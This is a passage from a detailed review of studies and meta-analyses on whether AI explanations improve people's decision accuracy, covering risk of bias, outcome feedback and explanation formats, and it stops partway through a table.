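Other organisations have to provide explanations for transparency or accountability, whether or not these improve decisions. They mainly need to know whether explanations make people less accurate. Haag's result is useful to them even though the gain is small, because the interval almost rules out a loss of accuracy on average. Explanations could still reduce accuracy in particular settings, so these organisations still have reason to test them on their own tasks.

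### Whether weaker studies produce the gain

Flaws in an experiment can make explanations look more helpful than they are. For example, researchers may drop participants who fail an attention check, and more people may fail it in the explanation group because they have more to read. The people left in that group would then be more careful on average than those in the advice-only group, and they may score higher even if the explanations didn't help them.

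Haag rated every study with RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging the risk of bias in randomized trials. It covers five possible sources of bias:

- how researchers assigned people to groups
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing results
- how researchers measured the outcome
- selective reporting

An assessor answers set questions about each source of bias, such as whether the order of assignment was random. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Of the 33 studies, 17 were at low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four were at high risk. Many articles included too little detail about how people were assigned to groups, or no check that the groups were alike at the start. In others, eligible participants were excluded after assignment.

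The table gives the added effect of explanations by risk of bias in both versions of the analysis.

| Risk of bias | 2026 version (95% interval) | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.07 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) | −0.02 |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 0.38 |
| All studies | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.09 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | not given |

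In the 2026 version, the three risk-of-bias groups differ significantly (p = 0.02), and Haag describes a clear trend of larger gains at higher risk of bias. Nearly all of that difference comes from the large gains in the high-risk studies. The gap between the low-risk studies and those with some concerns could easily be due to chance, and in Haag's 2024 version the low-risk studies had the larger gain of the two. A safer conclusion is that four studies, which supply nine of the 68 comparisons, report unusually large benefits and have serious weaknesses.

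Haag calls the effect in the middle group statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.02, but the printed interval includes zero, so they can't both be right. An estimate of 0.11 with that interval implies a p-value of about 0.13. The same table has a similar error in the comparison with unaided people, where it lists a p-value below 0.001 but the text gives 0.06. The middle group's p-value is therefore probably the mistake, in which case only the high-risk studies show a significant gain when each group is analyzed separately.

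Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). Haag infers that the true contribution of explanations is probably smaller than the headline figure. That is reasonable, but the loss of significance, from p = 0.02 to p = 0.06, makes the change look bigger than it is. The estimate fell by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The low-risk studies alone give 0.05, with an interval that includes both zero and the full 0.09.

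The ratings involve judgment. One RoB 2 criterion is whether researchers followed an analysis plan fixed in advance, and few studies in this field publish one. Haag rated a study as low risk if a missing plan was its only problem, because researchers in many areas are not expected to have one. A stricter assessor would have moved some low-risk studies into the middle group, which would leave the high-risk group unchanged but make the low-risk estimate less certain.

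The high-risk studies may also differ from the rest in their tasks or explanations, since studies were not randomly assigned to a level of risk. The pattern reverses in the comparison with unaided people, where low-risk studies show a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although the difference is not significant.

Researchers may also publish small studies only when the results are striking. Egger's test checks for this by testing whether less precise studies report larger effects. Haag found no significant sign of it (intercept 0.27, interval −0.54 to 1.07, p = 0.52). Multiplying the intercept by a study's standard error gives the amount by which that study overstates the effect. For a typical standard error of 0.2, an intercept of 0.27 would mean an excess of about 0.05, more than half of the pooled gain of 0.09. The estimate is too uncertain to justify a correction,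 but a bias too small for the test to detect could account for much of the gain.

### Whether a confidence score belongs with the advice

The answer also depends on what people in the advice-only group see. Haag allows that group to see confidence scores, while Schemmer and colleagues do not. Some explanations in Haag's analysis are therefore compared with predictions that already come with some indication of how much to trust them. Haag lists this mix of baselines as a limitation.

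Bansal and colleagues' experiment with highlighted words counts towards the added effect only in Haag's analysis, and its results show why this difference between the analyses matters. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and the highlighting came in three versions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, taken from the chart by Schemmer and colleagues.

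| Reviews | Unaided | Prediction and confidence score | With highlighted words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 82.0 | 89.0 | 88.0, 87.5 and 88.0 |
| Books | 87.5 | 90.5 | 92.0, 91.0 and 92.0 |

Adding the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points on beer reviews and raised it by 0.5 to 1.5 points on book reviews, and the six differences average exactly zero. The highlighted words might still have improved accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone, but the experiment did not test this.

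In another study, visitors to a public art festival decided whether mushrooms were edible, using AI advice that included a confidence rating. Visitors who also saw which parts of the picture had influenced the advice did better. Haag's coding rule includes this favourable result, so it does not always lower the average.

If confidence scores help people, explanations have less to add when the baseline already includes those scores. In the two direct tests in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, confidence scores barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the choice of baseline makes little difference. Without those two tests, their estimate is 0.11, close to Haag's 0.09, so the disagreement over coding does not explain why only one of the two averages is significant.

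A few of Haag's other comparisons are less well controlled than the general rules suggest. For one income-prediction study, the advice-only group and the explanation group come from different experiments by the same researchers, so random assignment does not guarantee that the groups were alike. Haag's appendix says that even the advice-only group in a study of fake hotel reviews saw explanations. This may be an error, but if it is accurate, the study compares one kind of explanation with others and does not measure the effect of adding explanations. Neither study can have much influence on the average, since leaving out any one study hardly changes it.

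### Several results from one study

Haag gets 68 comparisons from 29 studies because many of them tested several explanations against one advice-only group. Like Schemmer and colleagues, Haag divides the shared group's participants among the comparisons.

Splitting a shared control group between two comparisons avoids counting it twice. Suppose that 100 people get advice only, 100 get advice with highlighted features and 100 get advice with examples. If outcomes are measured in standard deviations, the sampling variance of each comparison with the advice-only group is about 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. If the two comparisons were independent, their average would have half that variance, or 0.01. But both use the same advice-only group, so chance error in that group does not average out, and the correct variance is 0.015. Splitting the group into two halves of 50 raises the variance of each comparison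 to 1/100 + 1/50 = 0.03. The two comparisons are then independent, and their average has the correct variance of 0.015.

The division still leaves the two estimates correlated, so they look more alike than they should, which can hide some of the heterogeneity.

It also doesn't address a second kind of dependence. Results from one study share a task, an AI and a pool of participants, so their true effects are probably similar. If explanations happen to suit a task, three formats tested on that task are not three independent pieces of evidence that explanations work. Haag's model treats the 68 true effects as independent draws from the same distribution. True effects can also be similar across studies. For example, three of the articles come from overlapping research teams, use the same kind of mushroom-picking task, and report that explanations helped.

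How much this matters depends on how similar the true effects are within a study. In the extreme case, all explanations in a study have the same true effect, and there are only 29 independent draws. A rough calculation from Haag's reported figures then gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.19, which narrowly includes zero. The correct interval is probably between this one and the published one in width. The estimate of 0.09 might not change, but a p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence against a zero effect.

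Better methods exist for data like these. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the three-level model from their 2024 meta-analysis with robust variance estimation. Robust variance estimation calculates the standard error from the variation between whole experiments, so it does not need to assume that results within an experiment are independent. It also bases the test on the number of experiments rather than the number of results. Haag offers the data set on request, so another team could apply the same method to the 68 comparisons and check whether the gain remains significant.

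### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

No other meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to pool the added effect of explanations across general tasks. The closest recent work either counts results without averaging them or uses a different baseline.

A 2026 scoping review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, takes the first approach. Of 13 studies that tested how explanations affect performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The count leaves out how large the effects were and how precisely each study measured them, so it can't distinguish no average gain from a small one that most studies were too small to detect.

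*AutoAnalysis* is far larger, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI as of October 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents search the literature, select the studies and extract the results. People with AI did better than unaided people, with an average effect size of 0.53, and the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The team's 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older systems, had found no such difference between AI with and without explanations.

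This result is encouraging for the view that explanations help, but it does not measure what they add to advice, because the baseline is people with no AI. As in 2024, the comparison is also between different experiments, which may differ in more than their explanations. Performance includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many study features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and describe the differences as exploratory. They also found larger gains over unaided people in smaller experiments, so if experiments with explanations tended to be small, that alone could produce the pattern.

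The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which examines explanations together with outcome feedback, likewise measures synergy and not the added effect.

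## The view that explanations help when people can learn from feedback

The average gain could be small even if explanations help a lot in a minority of experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that explanations become useful when people can find out afterwards whether the AI was right. An explanation helps someone judge a prediction only if they know which explanations tend to come with correct predictions, and most experiments never tell participants the correct answers.

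### How feedback could make an explanation useful

Suppose a loan officer and an AI are each right about 70 of 100 applicants. For 50 of them, the explanation gives missed payments as the main reason for the AI's prediction, and the AI is right 45 times. For the other 50, the main reason given is how long the applicant has lived at one address, and the AI is right only 25 times. The officer is right 35 times in each group. If the officer followed the AI in the first group and ignored it in the second, 80 decisions would be correct, ten more than either would get right alone.

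To do this, the officer has to know that the AI is more reliable when its prediction rests on missed payments. The officer may guess this from common sense, but can learn how large the difference is only by seeing outcomes over time. Without that feedback, a convincing explanation can persuade the officer whether or not the prediction is right, as happened in several of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues reviewed.

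Berger and colleagues also expect that feedback will teach people how accurate their own judgments are, and that explanations will draw their attention to the details that matter in a case. They cite older research on judgment, in which people's answers came close to those of probability theory after they experienced the odds through repeated trials, but not after they read about them.

To find out how often experiments allow this kind of learning, they went back to the 370 effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Two coders independently recorded the design behind each effect size, and Berger settled disagreements. The typical experiment had a single session with no practice trials and no outcome feedback, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten of the 74 papers gave feedback in any condition, although they supply 98 of the effect sizes. Only three of those ten papers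 examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial, and none randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. In a separate survey of 124 studies of human–AI decision-making, only six offered feedback.

Researchers sometimes leave feedback out on purpose. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The experimenters withheld the correct answers to avoid influencing participants' trust in the AI. Withholding answers is sensible when studying how people first react to explanations, but it also prevents participants from learning which explanations to believe.

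### What an ideal reasoner could work out

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) criticize these experiments more generally in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if a perfectly rational person, given the same information, could have worked out the best choice. That person would need to know the options, how the experimenters score each answer, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth.

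In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight after seeing an AI's prediction of whether it will be late. The participants know that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights run late. A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose that the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that both kinds of mistake cost the participant the same. If half of all flights run late, a flight that the AI expects to be late has an 80% chance of being late, so the participant should not book it. If only one flight in ten runs late, the chance is

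0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31,

and the participant should book. Without the overall rate of late flights, even an ideal reasoner could not tell which choice was better. A chart of the features behind the prediction would not supply the missing number. Outcome feedback eventually would, but Hullman and colleagues point out that each trial teaches very little, so an experiment that relies on feedback alone needs many trials.

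Of 46 reviewed studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, 39 used a task with a correct answer and drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition.

Berger and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt pessimistic conclusions about people working with AI, but it gives less reason to doubt the estimates of what explanations add. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show whether giving people an AI's advice changes their accuracy, even when the participants lack information. The same reasoning applies to giving them an explanation. So Haag's average gain of 0.09 is still an estimate of what explanations add in experiments as researchers usually run them, though explanations might add more in better-specified experiments.

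Three experiments from earlier sections also appear in Hullman and colleagues' sample, and they do not fit the idea that explanations help more when tasks are better specified. Hullman and colleagues judged that participants had enough information in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but too little in the experiments on online toxicity and on the fat content of meals. Only the experiment on meals found a benefit from explanations, though three experiments are too few to establish a pattern.

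### Synergy with and without feedback

After recoding the experiments, Berger and colleagues tested whether feedback was associated with higher synergy, which is how much the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They used Bayesian model averaging, fitting many statistical models with different assumptions, such as whether feedback makes a difference and whether there is publication bias. The final estimate is an average across the models, with more weight on those that account better for the data.

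A *Bayes factor* compares the models that include an effect with those that set it to exactly zero. A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely under the models with the effect. A factor of 1 favours neither side, and a factor below 1 favours no effect. Berger and colleagues started with equal odds for the two sides, so a Bayes factor of B corresponds to a probability of B / (1 + B) that the effect exists. A factor of 3 gives 75%, and a factor of 21 gives about 95%. These probabilities also depend on the assumptions built into the models about how large effects are likely to be. A 95% *credible interval* is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the models are right, and it depends on the same assumptions.

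The table gives the synergy estimates. The estimates for results without explanations come from the supplement to an earlier preprint by Berger and colleagues, and the last two counts were calculated by subtraction.

| Results | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% credible interval) | Bayes factor for non-zero synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 1.4 |
| All, feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.9 |
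| With explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 17.1 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 4.0 |
| Without explanations, no feedback | 124 | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | 0.5 |
| Without explanations, feedback | 74 | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.4 |

Among results with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher when people also got feedback (interval 0 to 0.94). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, that is 6 points. The Bayes factor of 21 is strong evidence that feedback and synergy are associated in this group. Among results without explanations, the factor was 0.59, which is slight evidence of no difference. Over all 370 effect sizes, the difference was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69), with a factor of only 2.4.

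Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is. If they are right, the near-zero averages in the other meta-analyses reflect a setting where explanations are unlikely to help.

### How much the comparison can show

The table's clearest result is the negative one for explanations without feedback. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback is much less certain. Its Bayes factor of 4 corresponds to an 80% probability that synergy differs from zero, and the credible interval includes a shortfall of 0.18. The preprint's supplement lists only four papers that combined feedback with explanations, so all 24 effect sizes come from those four and are much weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be.

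Berger and colleagues' reanalysis reports 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues' preprint lists 142. The counts should match because the reanalysis took its coding of explanations from Vaccaro and colleagues, and it is unclear why they don't. If 30 results are in the wrong group, that could matter, because one of the groups contains only 24.

Berger and colleagues also did not directly test whether feedback matters more when people see explanations. They fitted separate models to the results with and without explanations, then compared the conclusions. They found strong evidence that feedback matters with explanations, where it makes a difference of 0.60, and no evidence that it matters without them, where the difference is about 0.12. If the two estimates were independent and roughly normally distributed, the interval for the gap between them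 would run from about −0.2 to 1.1, which includes zero.

The most serious problem is that experiments with feedback also differ from the others in other ways. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is one of the four studies that combined feedback and explanations, and several features of its design made synergy easier to achieve. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On reviews, participants earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

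Participants beat both the AI and unaided people, even when they saw only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on beer reviews, book reviews or law school admission questions. In a comparison between experiments, this study counts as one where explanations, feedback and positive synergy occurred together, even though the explanations contributed nothing measurable to the synergy.

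One result does fit the learning view. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw the words behind its prediction were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. On the other two tasks, the same kind of explanation made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that people working alone rarely made, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned from these obvious errors to rely on the AI less. Every participant received feedback, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it.

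### Feedback and the added effect of explanations

Synergy also measures something different from what explanations add to advice. The table's closest estimate of that added effect comes from comparing rows with and without explanations. With feedback, synergy is 0.32 higher when explanations are given, and without feedback it is 0.17 lower. These comparisons are still between different experiments, so a better test is to look within experiments that gave everyone feedback and randomly assigned the explanations.

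Four papers combined feedback and explanations. Two of them, by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues, were discussed earlier, and neither found a benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave every participant feedback.

Alufaisan and colleagues also reviewed five earlier papers that compared advice with and without explanations. The two that reported a benefit from explanations gave participants no feedback. The two that did give feedback found either no benefit or lower accuracy. One of these was the income experiment that supplied two rows of Schemmer and colleagues' table, both negative. Together with Alufaisan and colleagues' own two results, that makes four comparisons from experiments with feedback, three of them negative. The tasks differ too much for this to show that feedback makes explanations harmful. But if feedback were usually enough to make explanations useful,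 these experiments should have found a gain.

Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the experiments explained the pattern in their reanalysis. They ran 12 further models, each adding one of the moderators that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12. This makes it less likely that any one of those features produced the whole result, but several acting together, or features that nobody coded, could still have done so. For example, one moderator is whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone, but it does not measure how closely matched they are, which Bansal and colleagues controlled.

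A second reply is that the estimates may be too low. Most papers report average accuracy over all trials, including early ones in which people have had little chance to learn. Accuracy in later trials would be a fairer measure. In three data sets where they could examine individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that people relied more on a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals, but not otherwise. This is good evidence that people learn how much to rely on an AI, but it doesn't show that explanations are among the signals they learn from.

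They also accept that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. The preprint stated that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can learn from feedback, but the published article says "mainly". An easier next step would be to code Haag's 29 studies for whether participants received feedback. Nearly all of them randomly assigned explanations, so this would show whether the added effect of explanations is larger when participants learn the answers.

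### An experiment that varied both

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, tested explanations and feedback together in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants saw the ages of two people who had met at a speed-dating event, how they had rated each other, and how similar their interests were. They then estimated the chance that the couple would want a second date. After judging all the couples alone, participants went through them again and could revise their answers after seeing predictions from an AI that was about 79% accurate.

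In this second round, Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of six conditions. Participants saw no explanation, a global one showing which features mattered to the AI overall, or a local one showing which features mattered for that couple. Half of each group learned after every answer whether the couple had matched. Each person's error was the distance between their final estimate and the outcome, which counts as 100% for a match and 0% otherwise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the effects in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning smaller errors.

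| Effect on error | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | −0.27 to −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Global explanation | −0.17 to 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
| Local explanation | −0.15 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.12 |

Ahn and colleagues found that feedback clearly reduced errors in their first experiment but not in their second, and that explanations had no significant effect in either. The crucial test of the learning view is whether explanations work better with feedback than without, and they found no such interaction in either experiment. For global explanations in the first experiment, the interval for the interaction ran from −0.13 to 0.17, which provides no evidence that feedback made explanations more useful.

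Those figures can't be compared directly with the 0.60 from the reanalysis because the scales are different. Ahn and colleagues divided the effects by the spread of single answers, which is wider than the spread of people's average scores over ten answers. If a person's errors on different couples were unrelated, an effect would be about three times as large on the scale of average scores. The interval is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit from combining explanations with feedback.

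The experiment also gave people little chance to learn, with only two practice couples and ten that counted towards the results. Even someone who kept perfect count over ten cases could estimate the accuracy of a 79% accurate AI only to within about 25 percentage points either way. Learning which explanations to trust would take longer, because each kind would appear in only some of the cases.

With so few cases, people seem to have overreacted to individual results. Feedback raised the share of answers that went past the AI's prediction from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it from 3.2% to 6.6%. Although the AI was usually better than they were, people who followed it and ended up further from the truth gave its advice less weight on the next couple and made larger errors.

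Some of the gain from feedback in the first experiment may also come from Ahn and colleagues' use of absolute error. Someone who believes that a match is 70% likely has an expected error of 0.42 if they answer 70%, but only 0.30 if they answer 100%. More extreme answers can therefore reduce the average error even if participants judge the couples no better. Participants' pay depended on squared error, which rewards honest estimates. Hullman and colleagues warn against paying participants by one measure and evaluating them by another. Ahn and colleagues did run additional checks with squared error.

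### Experiments on learning over time

Longer experiments give people more chance to learn. *Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025) reports one in which 458 people predicted the next symbol in a repeating sequence over 80 trials. Those who saw AI advice with explanations learned faster than those who saw advice only or had no AI. After 40 trials the experimenters took the AI away, and the people who had seen explanations coped better with the loss. The benefit was much smaller when the sequence was harder. This experiment is the most direct support for the learning view among recent ones, because it compares explanations with advice only and follows people over time. However, a fixed sequence is unusually easy to learn, and loan applications and medical cases do not follow one.

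Other experiments measure how well people do on their own after working with an AI. In *Tell me more, tell me more*, Förster, Broder and colleagues had 573 people match Google Street View pictures to cities, and found that people learned more from an AI's feedback when it came with explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people in which some explanations compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. These explanations improved people's own skill at recommending exercises more than ordinary explanations did, with no loss of accuracy while they had the AI's help.

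The evidence on lasting skill is mixed. Participants in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) did three tasks in a row, with AI help only in the second. Their accuracy rose while they had help, but on the third task they did no better than on the first. Predictions alone helped them as much as predictions with explanations.

Explanations could also improve people's skills without making their AI-assisted decisions more accurate. A trainee doctor might learn from explanations and later diagnose more accurately without the AI, even if the explanations made no difference to the diagnoses during training. The meta-analyses would show no benefit, because they measure accuracy only while people have the AI's advice. For an organisation that trains staff, the later gain could matter more than accuracy during training.

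### When feedback is available outside the laboratory

In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were shown the right answers adapted their reliance on a language model's advice to its accuracy within a few rounds. According to the same paper, such explicit feedback may be rare in realistic settings. The result of a job application or business decision depends on many things besides the advice, and some historical or political questions never get a definite answer. In lending, a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

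One way around this is to train people on past cases with known answers before they start work. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment like this, although participants had to predict the AI's decision rather than the right answer. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then did 20 without it. The experimenters varied how often the explanations correctly described the AI's behaviour. When the explanations were always correct, participants did better than chance from the seventh practice case onwards. When the explanations were 85% correct, participants' predictions during practice were not reliably better than guessing. Practice with feedback may therefore achieve little if the explanations are sometimes wrong, and Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that leading explanation methods frequently disagree with one another.

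## Whether the format of the explanation matters

The average gain from explanations could also be small because some formats help and others do not. Haag sorted the 68 comparisons of advice with and without explanations into three groups by explanation format and pooled each group separately.

### The average for each format

The table gives the added effect of each format. The number of articles comes from a count of Haag's appendix, and some articles appear in more than one row.

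| Format | Added effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | p | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | below 0.01 | 19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.62 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | 0.83 | 6 |

Only feature attribution has a significant average, but each p-value in the table compares one format with zero, so the p-values don't show that feature attribution is better than the other formats. Haag's test for differences between the three gives p = 0.49. If the averages were independent, feature attribution would be ahead of examples by 0.04 (interval from about −0.18 to 0.26) and ahead of counterfactuals by 0.13 (interval from −0.12 to 0.38).

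Feature attribution stands out mainly because researchers have studied it more. If example-based explanations also had a true effect of 0.11, the existing evidence would have only about a one-in-five chance of showing a significant result. The same lack of data weakens Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The intervals are so wide that one format could be better than another by two or three percentage points without the test detecting it.

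The three averages also come from largely different experiments, which differ in more than format. Four of the seven articles on examples used photographs (of meals, bees, mushrooms, and dogs and other objects), but apparently none of the six on counterfactuals did. If any explanation added 0.15 on photographs and nothing on other material, and every article counted equally, examples would average 0.09 and counterfactuals zero. That gap would be as large as the one in the table, even though format made no difference.

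Differences in the accuracy of the AI and of the participants can also mislead comparisons between formats. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, the AI was right 75% of the time and unaided people 46%. On Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task, the figures were 69% and 64%. An explanation that persuades people to follow the AI more often can therefore raise accuracy much more on the meals task, whatever its format.

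The counterfactual average is also hard to interpret because it includes other kinds of explanation. Two of the six articles tested rules such as anchors, which Haag groups with counterfactuals although people would use them differently. A counterfactual shows a loan officer which detail would reverse the prediction if it changed, while an anchor lists the details that are enough to determine the prediction, which implies that the officer can ignore the rest. A third article, on lending, showed people predicted outcomes, which Haag also treats as counterfactuals.

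In Schemmer and colleagues' chart, the three results for rules in these two articles are −0.55, 0.28 and 0.59. Weighted by precision, they average about −0.06, so removing them might barely change the counterfactual average. But they widen the spread of the counterfactual results, and the −0.55 is the doubtful figure for the reoffending task. The −0.02 in the table is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of counterfactuals.

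### Rules and examples for insulin doses

An experiment that randomly assigns people to different formats on the same task avoids most of these problems. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) did this with 45 people without diabetes, who imagined that they had it. For each case, they saw three facts, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and the temperature, and chose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. One group saw only the AI's advice, a second saw the advice with a rule, and a third saw the advice with examples.

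The rule gave the threshold behind the advice and a counterfactual, which was what the AI would have advised on the other side of that threshold. The examples were two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been right. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested well-made versions of each format, not the output of any particular software.

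Participants first practised on 18 cases, learning after each whether they had chosen correctly. They then decided 30 more. The AI used partly wrong thresholds and was right in two-thirds of cases. Accuracy was highest with examples and lowest with advice only, but the differences between the groups were not significant in the original analysis (p = 0.19).

The researchers had expected the opposite ranking, because they thought rules would teach people how the AI worked and so help them spot its mistakes, while examples would mostly persuade. In a companion experiment with 45 other people, rules helped participants identify which fact had decided the advice. But neither format helped them predict what the AI would advise in new situations, which may be why rules did not clearly improve decisions.

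This experiment also produced the largest gain in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, g = 1.36 for examples. That estimate is based on 15 people who saw examples and half of the 15-person advice-only group, rounded up to eight. The interval runs from 0.40 to 2.32, and even the lower end would be a large gain for this research.

The original test suggests a smaller effect. Van der Waa and colleagues report an F of 1.716, where F compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. If the averages were 65%, 70% and 73%, as in Schemmer and colleagues' chart, this F implies a standard deviation of about 12 points within groups, so the 8-point gain from 65% to 73% is g = 0.65. The chart shows standard deviations of only 5 to 9 points, which would have made the difference between the three groups significant, at about p = 0.01.

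Part of the discrepancy seems to come from splitting the advice-only group. Its standard deviation in the chart is 6.13, which matches an interval of exactly 5 points either side of the average for eight people. But the interval in the original figure presumably describes all 15 people, which would make the standard deviation 9.09, the same as the chart's value for the rule group. Correcting this alone lowers g to about 1.1. Because Haag reused some of these statistics, the inflated result may also have raised the average for examples in the table above.

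### Catching the AI's mistakes about meals

The experiment on meals found a clearer difference between formats, but only when the AI was wrong. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people 24 photographs of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal. They analysed data from 102 people, of whom 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its advice and 65 saw its advice with explanations.

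Those 65 people saw examples for half of the photographs and lists of ingredients for the other half, in random order. Each set of examples showed four plates that the AI judged similar to the one in the photograph. Each list gave the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Schemmer and colleagues call the lists rule-based, although they were not if-then rules. Because everyone saw both formats, the comparison doesn't depend on two groups being alike, but what people learned from one format could have carried over to the other.

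The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two, since the AI was right on 18 of the 24 photographs.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 78 | 63 | 74 |
| List of ingredients | 81 | 48 | 73 |

When the AI was wrong, people were 15 points more accurate with examples than with ingredients (p = 0.01). Examples make the AI's mistakes easy to see. When it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for instance, the photographs of fries clearly didn't match the churros beside them. When the AI was right, people were slightly more accurate with ingredients, but the difference wasn't significant. Overall accuracy was about the same with both.

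These figures suggest that the better format depends on how often the AI is wrong. Examples gain 15 points when the AI is wrong and lose 3 when it is right, so they would come out ahead if the AI were wrong in more than one case out of six, and the ingredients would if it were wrong less often. This threshold is only a rough guide because the 3-point difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

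Their evidence that explanations improve on advice alone is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests. The test of the 6-point gain appears to treat 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people. When Schemmer and colleagues compared people instead of answers, the interval for the gain ran from −0.01 to 1.02, which includes zero.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which format worked better. Most preferred the list of ingredients (63%) and trusted the AI more with it (65%), even though participants caught fewer mistakes with it. In a follow-up, 11 people did the task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people examine them more carefully. The same could apply to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), in which people thought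 aloud while predicting incomes with feature-based and example-based explanations.

### Other comparisons of formats

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation with advice alone on two tasks. They recruited 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. Some saw which features mattered to the AI (feature importance), some saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and others saw either similar cases or counterfactuals.

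Wang and Yin chose these tasks because people know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Wang and Yin concluded that explanations have very different effects on tasks people know well and tasks they don't. According to Haag's summary, feature importance was the most effective format on both tasks. These findings are compatible, because the same format can be the most effective on both tasks and still help much more on one of them.

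Even this experiment was too small to detect modest differences between formats. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people on the reoffending task and 112 on the forest task. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two formats of about 0.32 on the first task or 0.37 on the second. Those differences are three or four times the average gain from explanations.

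Seven of the 23 articles in Haag's analysis of added effects tested more than one of the three formats on the same task. The most recent are from 2024. The table lists each article's findings, as summarised in Haag's appendix.

| Task | Formats compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and dog breeds in photographs | Feature attribution, examples | Examples more effective |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | Feature attribution, examples | Examples most effective |
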